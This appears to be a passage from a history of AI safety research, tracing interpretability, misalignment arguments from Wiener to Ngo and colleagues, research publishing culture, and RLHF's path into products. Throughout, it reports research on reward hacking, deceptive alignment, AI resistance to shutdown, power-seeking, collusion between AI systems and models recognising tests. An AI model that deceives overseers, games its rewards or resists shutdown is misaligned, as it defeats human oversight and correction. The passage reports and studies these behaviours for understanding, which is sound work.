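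Both communities studied language models, often with similar methods, but only one presented the work mainly as protection against catastrophe and gave it a new name. That community accounted for much of the subject's later growth, but it also had Anthropic's research, a training programme for newcomers, and millions of dollars in grants from charities concerned about AI risk, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the growth was due to the framing. Saphra and Wiegreffe emphasise the money and the opportunities, and suggest that NLP researchers began calling their own work "mechanistic" partly because students and funders were looking for that word.

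Mechanistic interpretability moved quickly into capability venues once it started to appear there. Papers were presented at the main conferences in 2023, and ICML hosted a dedicated workshop in 2024. That year ICLR published work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, only a few of them active at once. An online report from Anthropic had prompted a rush of research on the method in 2023, though NLP researchers had been studying sparse features since at least 2018. The newer mechanistic researchers largely bypassed the ACL's specialised tracks, even after BlackboxNLP's organisers invited them. The division has since narrowed in some places. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and smaller safety organisations with academics from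 Harvard, MIT and Northeastern.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that people worried about catastrophic risk might one day lose interest in mechanistic interpretability. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team, one of the field's most prominent, had moved away over the past year from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, which was part of the field's original ambition. The team would now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. The paper recommended that researchers try the simplest methods first, including asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and design more complicated ones only if these fail.

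Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). One influence was Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could recognise when it was being tested, which can make a safety test misleading. In that work, a simple technique called steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, had worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

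The new approach answers the old complaint that interpretability papers show little except that their methods are appealing. It resembles the evaluation on real tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended in 2017. But it brings back the difficulty that Lipton identified, since researchers can use a proxy task to measure only what they have already thought to measure. For example, a team that judged the pneumonia models by their AUC had no reason to look for the asthma rule.

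Critics have raised versions of this objection. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and imagined asking Newton or Darwin to predict the effects of their theories before devising them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay in circulation by June 2026, argues that interpretability methods take extra work, yet under the new rules must beat methods that never look inside the model. It says research will then survive because it improves a metric, whether or not it helps anyone understand the system. The essay is equally critical of newer tools that turn a model's internal activity into written explanations, because the program that writes the explanation can describe thoughts the model never had.

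The essay argues that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving measured results. DeepMind's plan leaves some room for both, since researchers may follow their curiosity if they set a time limit and then test their findings on a proxy task. That would probably be enough for discoveries that can be applied quickly, but it would be a poor way to find another rule like the asthma one unless someone already suspected it and had built a task to detect it.

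## How warnings about misaligned goals were rewritten as engineering problems

The worry about *misalignment*, a system's pursuit of goals that its designers or users did not intend, is older than any of the machine-learning conferences. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician known for his work on automatic control, lectured in Chicago on machines that learn, and *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that a person has not put in, from which many people concluded that a machine must always remain under human control.

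Wiener's main counterexample was an IBM program that played checkers. It reviewed its past games, identified which factors had mattered most in its wins, and changed the weight it gave to each. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous just by being faster than people, even if it was no cleverer. It might finish a task before its operators understood what it was doing, so they wouldn't know to switch it off in time. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum productivity may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice the country to win on points. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better check that they have given it "the purpose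 which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had helped to popularise the term "machine learning" the year before, wrote the checkers program. He published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones it derives by following the programmer's rules. It can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

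The press took Samuel's side. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page headlined "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". Samuel called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962).

Samuel's claim that a machine must be told how to proceed has held up worst of the premises that later systems put to the test. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a simulated robot that researchers trained to grab a ball with a claw, using people's judgements of its performance. Without being told to, it learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball, and the judges rewarded it.

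Another experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe also casts doubt on Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions. An agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers gave it more keys than boxes, it skilfully went on collecting keys it had no use for. Its apparent goal was not the one the researchers had specified, and it did not follow from that goal by any rule they had written.

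A defender of Samuel could reply that people still supplied the program, the rewards and the training environment, so nothing came out that they had not put in. That is true, but read this way, the principle does not assure people that they can predict what will come out. No later system has settled whether a machine can have a will, but Wiener's argument did not depend on it, because the bottle factory in his example ruins its owner by following instructions.

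### Useful subgoals and a sceptical panel

Samuel had allowed that a machine might form subsidiary intentions, and the next important version of the argument was about those. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot built only to play good chess. It cannot win games while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire more. If someone changed its goal, it would win fewer games, so it has a reason to prevent that too. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

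The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the name "instrumental convergence thesis" to this idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it more briefly as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", a line that Ngo and colleagues quote.

Omohundro presented his paper at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a small meeting for people who already took human-level AI seriously. The wider field took up the question in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. The panel was generally sceptical that machines would improve themselves in a runaway "intelligence explosion", or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. But its members agreed that more research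 on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to reduce unexpected outcomes.

The panel doubted that the catastrophe would happen but still endorsed research that would help prevent it. Checking what a complex program will do is a respectable engineering problem, regardless of one's views on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

### A cleaning robot with five faults

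*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made the same move in much more detail. Its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design, and they illustrated each of their five problems with a robot that cleans offices:

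- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: if it earns its reward for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up or stop looking.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a dropped phone, but its owner has no time to check every item.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
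- Distributional change: habits it learned in one workplace may be dangerous in another.

Each problem came with possible solutions and suggestions for experiments. For side effects, one could subtract a penalty for disturbing the surroundings:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here s is the present state of the room, s₀ is the state it is compared with, d measures how different they are, and λ sets how much the difference matters. Suppose the short route past the vase saves time worth 5 points. The robot will go round if the penalty for breaking the vase is more than 5 points. Choosing s₀ is awkward, because if it is the room as the robot first found it, the robot will also try to stop other people from moving anything. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done very little. They also proposed testing such ideas in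 a toy world full of vases, where an agent must learn to avoid obstacles that nobody has told it about.

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated environments for testing agents for safety problems such as misaligned goals. Each environment has a visible reward, which the agent tries to earn, and a hidden score for how its designers wanted it to behave. Two standard learning agents did badly on them. Researchers could now measure a form of misalignment as the gap between the reward and the hidden score, though only in environments simple enough for someone to write down that score.

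*Concrete Problems* left out most of what made the earlier arguments alarming. Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligent agents with the wrong objective, but thought discussing such extreme scenarios was unnecessary and could make the debate speculative and imprecise. The cleaning robot in their examples does not resist being switched off, accumulate resources or improve its own design. It hides messes, a mild form of deception, but does not behave well for months to win its owner's trust.

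These omissions let researchers work on the problems without believing in a catastrophe, but also let them make progress without doing much about one. A robot that learns not to break a vase may have learned only to protect vases. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been most pessimistic about whether methods that work on a clumsy system would still work on one that understands how people are testing it, a question that the cleaning robot example does not cover.

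Amodei and colleagues posted *Concrete Problems* online as a preprint, and other researchers still cite it in that form. Its framing was supposed to suit conference review, but the paper became well known without going through it. Its influence is therefore better evidence of what readers found useful than of what reviewers would accept.

### Would a machine let people switch it off?

Other researchers put Omohundro's chess robot into mathematics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues did so in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which appeared at IJCAI, a general AI conference, the following year. A robot is considering an action worth U to its owner, where a negative U means harm, and it is unsure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. An owner who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if it is negative.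 Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The right-hand side is the better of acting at once and switching off, so the robot never loses by waiting. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the owner blocks the action in the bad case.

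Ngo and colleagues cite this paper for the finding that theoretical agents disable their off switches. More hopefully, the paper also finds that a robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if it is uncertain what people want and thinks they know better. This condition is quite demanding, because the more confident the robot is, the more reliable its owner must be. If the robot in this example is 95% sure that the action is good, it gains by waiting only if the owner makes the wrong decision less than 5% of the time.

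Ryan Carey raised a further objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). The robot's incentive to obey depends on it having roughly the right beliefs about what people might value. If a programmer gets those beliefs wrong, the robot may conclude that an order to shut down contains no useful information, and ignore it. The incentive can therefore fail when somebody has made a mistake, which is when an off switch is most useful.

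Alexander Turner and colleagues took a more general approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which NeurIPS published in 2021. They defined the power of a situation as roughly the value an agent can achieve from it, averaged over many possible goals. Staying switched on tends to score well by this measure. For example, an agent might be able to switch off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, switching off is worth 0.5 on average, and staying on is worth 0.75, the average of the best of three random values. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does best by staying on for three-quarters of the possible goals. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best for 99% of them.

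Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this counting argument. It needs no claim about what machines want, and a reviewer can check the proof without having any opinion about superintelligence. But it also rests on assumptions that make it hard to apply:

- The agent knows its environment completely and acts optimally. A trained neural network does neither.
- "Most goals" means most of the goals one gets by shuffling rewards among outcomes, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose and can include one for switching off on request.
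- Power in this sense is a matter of keeping options open. An agent can often do that without taking anything away from people.

The usual answer to the point about chosen rewards is that developers, by definition, don't choose a misaligned goal. That is fair, but training still shapes the goal, so it is not a random draw. Later work extended the result to some non-optimal agents, but Turner has warned against treating the original theorem as evidence about how trained models will behave.

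Experiments offer more direct evidence, though of mixed quality. Ngo and colleagues cite a study of text-based games in which language models trained to maximise their score took the most power-seeking actions. They cite another in which larger models, and models with more reinforcement learning (training by reward), more often expressed a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. A model's answers to questions about its wishes are weaker evidence than its actions in a game, and a game may reward grabbing power more than ordinary work does.

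### One argument for two audiences

By 2022, the engineering version of the argument had become separate from the catastrophic one. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, tried to reconnect them. That August he posted *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, and described it as an introduction for readers who know machine learning. He, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann then turned the argument into a paper, which ICLR published in 2024.

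The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds human performance on a wide range of intellectual tasks. It assumes that developers train AGI much as they trained ChatGPT, partly by rewarding answers that people like.

People reward what looks good to them, so a model can earn rewards by exploiting their mistakes, as the ball-grabbing robot did. A more capable model will also identify itself as a model in training and predict fairly well what its supervisors can check, so it can misbehave only where they won't notice. Penalising the misbehaviour they do catch may train it to misbehave more subtly. The model also learns goals that apply well beyond its training. For instance, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French. If such a broad goal is misaligned, behaving well during training serves it in two ways,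 because people will trust and deploy the model and training will leave the goal unchanged. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Once the model predicts that people can no longer correct it, behaving well no longer serves the goal in these ways.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* restores a warning that *Concrete Problems* had left out, that a model might use deception to protect a misaligned goal. Its argument starts from reward hacking, one of the five problems in the earlier paper. As evidence, it reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about its own design and training. GPT-4 also sorted news articles perfectly by whether they could have been in its training data, partly by using information about when that data ended. A deceptive model would need these abilities, but they don't show that a model will have a misaligned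 goal or use them to protect it. Ngo and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their concepts remain informal.

Comparing two versions of the paper gives an unusually clear view of how safety researchers adapt an argument to a venue. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) first posted the preprint two years before the conference and kept revising it. The preprint version compared here discusses GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

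| | Preprint | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract opens with | AGI may surpass people at many critical tasks | AI already matches or beats people in some narrow domains |
| Stated purpose | To argue that AGIs could learn goals that conflict with human interests | To "examine the technical difficulty" of aligning "hypothetical AGI systems" |
| Abstract ends with | Loss of human control over the world, and research to prevent it | AGIs that may appear aligned when they are not |
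| How AGIs might take power | Two scenarios in the main text | An appendix |
| Secret cooperation between AGIs | Main text | Absent from the main text |
| Research directions | Main text | An appendix |

Smaller changes follow the same pattern. "Large-scale risks" in the preprint's introduction became "large-scale tail risks" in the ICLR version, where "tail risk" is a statistician's term for something unlikely but severe. "Risks" to civilisation became "accident risks", the term *Concrete Problems* had preferred. Ngo had been blunter in the forum post, writing that without substantial action AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals, while both versions of the paper use "could".

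The central claim hardly changed. Both abstracts contain nearly the same sentence about AGIs that act deceptively, learn misaligned goals and seek power. The ICLR version still calls deploying power-seeking AGIs an unacceptable risk and argues that such systems would have an incentive to disempower people. The full paper makes the authors' fears clear, but someone who read only the abstract might think the subject was a difficulty in fine-tuning.

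The ICLR abstract also calls the work a position paper, a label the preprint uses only in its body. The conference version adds a note "for this reviewed manuscript", explaining that it mainly offers conceptual analysis of existing findings, as is typical of ICLR position papers, and reports no new experiments or theory. The note reads like an answer to someone who had asked, or might ask, what was new in the paper. It shows that the authors expected to have to defend this kind of contribution.

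The changes don't show much more than this. Conference papers have tight page limits, and speculative scenarios are an obvious thing to move to an appendix. The reviewers may have accepted the paper because they believed the argument, valued it as a survey or just thought the field should discuss it. By the time ICLR accepted the paper, ChatGPT had been public for over a year, so an argument about very capable language models would have seemed less remote under any title.

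The paper drew criticism as a forum post, before it was peer reviewed. One reader, trying to imagine how a sceptical machine-learning researcher would react, pointed out that Ngo's case against using some AGIs to supervise others appeared only in a footnote. Ngo's argument was that the AGIs might collude, and the reader suggested strengthening it. The preprint discusses collusion separately in the main text, but the main text of the ICLR version omits that discussion.

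A commenter on the post, apparently Ngo, wrote that to their knowledge this was the first time a major machine-learning conference had accepted a high-level case for misalignment as an existential risk. The commenter mentioned one partial exception, the ICML paper with the keys-and-boxes experiment. If that is right, such a case first reached a main conference nearly eight years after *Concrete Problems*, though it is impossible to say how much of the delay came from reviewers rejecting such papers and how much from researchers not submitting them.

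### Why many researchers stayed outside

Some safety researchers outside universities never tried to publish at machine-learning venues. David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, asked them why, and in 2023 he reported three common answers, which Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

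None of these answers mentions hostile reviewers. The field has mostly not rejected the researchers who give them, and it may not have noticed them either. But academics' attitudes probably discouraged people from trying. Krueger told Transformer, a publication about AI, that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the history of mechanistic interpretability, compared their suspicion to how one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". LessWrong made this worse, because a professor visiting the site might find careful technical work next to posts on transhumanism.

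Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that review takes about three months at even the fastest conferences, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". The delay matters more to someone who expects AGI within two years than to someone planning an academic career. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another safety organisation, said that someone who expects AGI that soon might feel there was no time to stand around writing.

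Most academics put up with the delay because jobs and grants depend on publications, but many safety researchers had another source of money. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls transformative AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder too, which puts it in an awkward position here. Researchers with such backing could hire staff, train newcomers and build a reputation without publishing conference papers. In Frickel and Gross's terms, the movement had found resources elsewhere and had less need to frame its ideas for the people who controlled academic jobs and grants.

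Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, also suggested a more cynical explanation, that not publishing protects people's work from competition. Anyone interested has to come and talk to them, and nobody more skilled will make the work obsolete. A commenter offered a much simpler explanation, that people find academic formatting and review boring and frustrating, so they exaggerate the burden. The commenter added that forum posts offer poor protection, because academics can reuse an idea from one without citing it. Krueger answered that he was describing the effect of not publishing and did not claim that people intended it. The simpler explanation seems more likely, and it fits the third answer he had heard.

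### Speed against scrutiny

The case for staying outside machine-learning conferences is stronger than Krueger's three answers suggest. One commenter on his post, who had worked full-time on alignment for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper, argued that preparing work for a conference can halve a project's real progress, or reduce it further if it changes what people choose to study. The commenter compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who should spend most of their time talking to each other in their own jargon. Another commenter, who had moved from neuroscience, found forum comments better than journal review because experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss posts in public.

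Part of the answer was that researchers weigh the trouble of writing a paper against what they will gain from it, but most of the gain goes to other people, who can check the work and build on it. So researchers will publish less than would be good for the field, even if each of them calculates correctly. The same commenter said that researchers can also easily mistake their work for progress when somebody else has already done it, which a reviewer could quickly have shown them. This had happened in mechanistic interpretability, where newcomers kept rediscovering methods from research on language.

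Ahmed and colleagues, in the ethnography described earlier, argue that the AI safety community's recruiting and research reinforce each other, because people who join through its forums, prizes and career advice also learn from them which claims to take seriously. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted the apes to talk, and read too much into anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that most papers on scheming come from a small and overlapping set of authors who already believed that AGI was near. Summerfield's group took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

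The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective companion to LessWrong. According to Transformer, a newcomer has to win the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and doing alignment research professionally is not enough to join. A conference, by contrast, will send an anonymous paper to a reviewer who has never heard of its authors and may dislike the topic.

Peer review should not get too much credit, however. Reviewers at ICLR 2018 accepted a batch of defences against adversarial examples that were broken within months, because other researchers could make a name by attacking them under agreed rules. Most alignment arguments have no such rules. An outsider who doubts that a future AGI will be deceptive has no experiment to run, so as a reviewer they could vote on the paper but not settle the question.

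Researchers inside AI companies face a different obstacle, which is internal review. A former OpenAI employee described a process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications and seldom commented on the papers' rigour. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Bypassing conference review does not remove this filter, and colleagues outside the company cannot correct for results they never see.

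Some of the community has been moving back towards formal review. One person who returned to Krueger's post two years later thought the community had moved significantly in the direction he wanted. In *An Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal for work that needs more scrutiny than a blog post gets but is unlikely to do well at a machine-learning conference, for instance because it does not improve a benchmark score. They plan to pay reviewers, print a summary written by a reviewer with each paper, and eventually publish papers about a month after submission. They expected to open submissions no earlier than April 2026.

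The old pressures appeared in the first discussion of the plan. A reader complained that phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" would put off ordinary academics, and was told that this was just how the organisers talked. Another asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy, arguing that the most important questions about alignment are philosophical. The organisers replied that they had not settled the journal's scope, but that publishing in fields with less objective standards would be risky for a new technical journal because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning."

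## How learning from human feedback moved from safety research into products

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped write *Concrete Problems*, which warned in 2016 that a robot may exploit a badly written reward. A year later they and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system without a hand-written reward. People watch two of the system's attempts at a task and choose the better one, and the system learns from their choices. By the end of 2022 OpenAI had used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. The method is probably the clearest case of a safety technique entering ordinary development.

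### Turning choices into a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by reward. Usually a programmer writes the formula for the reward. This is easy for a video game that keeps score, but much harder for a robot that has to clean a table. The new method replaced the formula with three processes that run side by side:

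- The program acts, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model.
- A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
- The reward model learns to predict the choices people have made so far.

To connect rewards with choices, Christiano and colleagues used a formula from older research on paired comparisons:

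P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) ÷ (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B. Suppose they are 3 and 2. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, so the formula predicts that a person will choose A with probability 20.1 ÷ 27.5, or 73%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 10 and 9 give the same answer. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in a similar way.

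Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If people keep choosing B, it lowers A's predicted reward or raises B's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because even an obvious comparison sometimes gets a careless answer. This reduces the 73% to about 71%, and the model never gives either choice a probability above 95%.

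### Teaching a robot to do backflips

In the best-known experiment, researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, which produced a less elegant flip. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the experiment does not show that an outsider would have done as well.

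Other experiments used contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Across eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each, and on one game the program never got past the first level. But Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost only about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing. According to their abstract in the NIPS proceedings, people had to judge about 0.1% of the program's interactions.

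The results also included two warnings. The claw described earlier, which only seemed to be holding a ball, came from this project, and the researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth. The other problem appeared when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the behaviour changes.

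### A small model that people preferred to GPT-3

OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the 2017 method to train it to do what users ask. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with a higher predicted reward. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers.

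The result was InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions. These contractors had helped train the model, but others who had contributed no training data preferred it at about the same rate.

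InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks where answers should use only the information provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. Its scores fell on some standard language tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They reduced this drop by mixing in some of the kind of training originally used for GPT-3. For the largest model, the imitation and reinforcement-learning stages together took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

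InstructGPT still had odd faults. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it suggested that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. More seriously, it usually followed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

### How the stated purpose changed

In 2017 the researchers described their purpose differently to different readers. The abstract of the NIPS paper is about communicating complex goals to machines and does not mention danger. The introduction links the difficulty of writing rewards to recent worries about misalignment, citing Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. In the conclusion, the researchers hope that powerful systems can work "in the service of complex human values". The companies were more direct with the public. OpenAI called the method a step towards building safe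 AI, and DeepMind (2017) warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour.

By 2022 the researchers were using safety vocabulary prominently. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that large language models "are not aligned with their users". Kahn (2022) reported the announcement in *Fortune* under the title *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, and explained the problem as making sure that an AI system does what people want. But the problem the researchers were working on had become more ordinary. They wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they judged success mainly by whether contractors liked the answers to customers' prompts.

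Ouyang and colleagues, who belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, were still concerned with aligning superhuman systems, and they wrote that human feedback was a building block for several proposals to do so. They also admitted that working on current models meant not directly facing problems that would arise only with superhuman systems. But it gave them evidence about which methods work, and a technique cheap enough for companies to adopt.

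"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022) also argued that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. A manager who had never heard of Bostrom could accept that argument. As Yang and colleagues point out, both this paper and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) changed the field's priorities by showing that a method worked, and neither was a position paper.

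### What absorption kept and what it lost

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its API in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. OpenAI (2022) said that ChatGPT used the same methods as InstructGPT, with some changes to the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies. OpenAI credited human feedback with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful answers, so safety was still part of how it presented the product.

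Preference training is now one of several stages in building a chatbot, and people supply only part of the judgements. Anthropic showed in late 2022 that a language model can make many of the comparisons by following written principles. In 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It keeps the formula from 2017 but bases an answer's reward on how much more likely the model has become to give that answer since this stage of training began. For mathematics and programming, developers also reward answers that a computer can check without human judgement.

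The move into products therefore kept the technique and some of its safety benefits, but narrowed the goal. The 2017 paper aimed to serve complex human values, while InstructGPT learned the preferences of a particular group, as Ouyang and colleagues openly acknowledge. Their contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time and followed instructions that OpenAI had written. The prompts came from customers, whose interests may differ from those of the people using their products. For example, a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible.

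Human judges could also still be fooled. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. This is a mild version of what the claw did, since the system learned to produce what impressed its judges. Being fooled matters more when an answer is too difficult for people to check, the case that had worried safety researchers most. Companies could adopt the technique without solving this problem because their customers were already happier with the answers.

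### Did human feedback help safety or speed up AI?

ChatGPT's success started an argument among safety researchers about whether work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had done more harm than good. Christiano defended the work in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that it is hard to work on deeper alignment problems before anyone has tried the basic solution. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from such judgements.

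Christiano thought the commercial effect was small. He wrote that imitating good examples worked nearly as well and that companies would eventually have developed learning from human feedback. He also argued that holding it back could be dangerous, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then face a more abrupt change when they found out.

One critic in the comments replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic argued that it had removed a commercial bottleneck, because companies could now stop chatbots from saying the kind of embarrassing things that had ruined earlier products. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credited human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success.

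Christiano gave more credit to other differences. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and had made it much easier to try, and many users had not realised how far language models had come since GPT-3. He said that the version of OpenAI's earlier model trained by reinforcement learning was only modestly better than the version trained to imitate highly rated answers. Other commenters noted that the two versions might also have differed in their data. In a cleaner comparison, contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model that had only imitated their examples. That seems like more than a small improvement, though it measures what contractors liked and not what customers would pay for.

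The two sides were closer on the numbers than they first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. But the critic thought the $10 billion would do more harm than most AI investment because more of it would go directly towards building AGI.

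Another commenter saw a dilemma in Christiano's defence. If companies would have developed human feedback anyway, safety researchers achieved little by doing it first, and if not, they are responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. That is reasonable, but nobody in the discussion could measure the benefit. A few weeks of acceleration would be worth accepting if the technique later helps to align much more capable systems, but not if it mostly makes their faults harder to notice.

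### When safety scores follow capability

Christiano also warned against treating all progress on human feedback as progress on alignment. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a more general version of this mistake in *Safetywashing*, the word they use for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, so they were criticising their own field.

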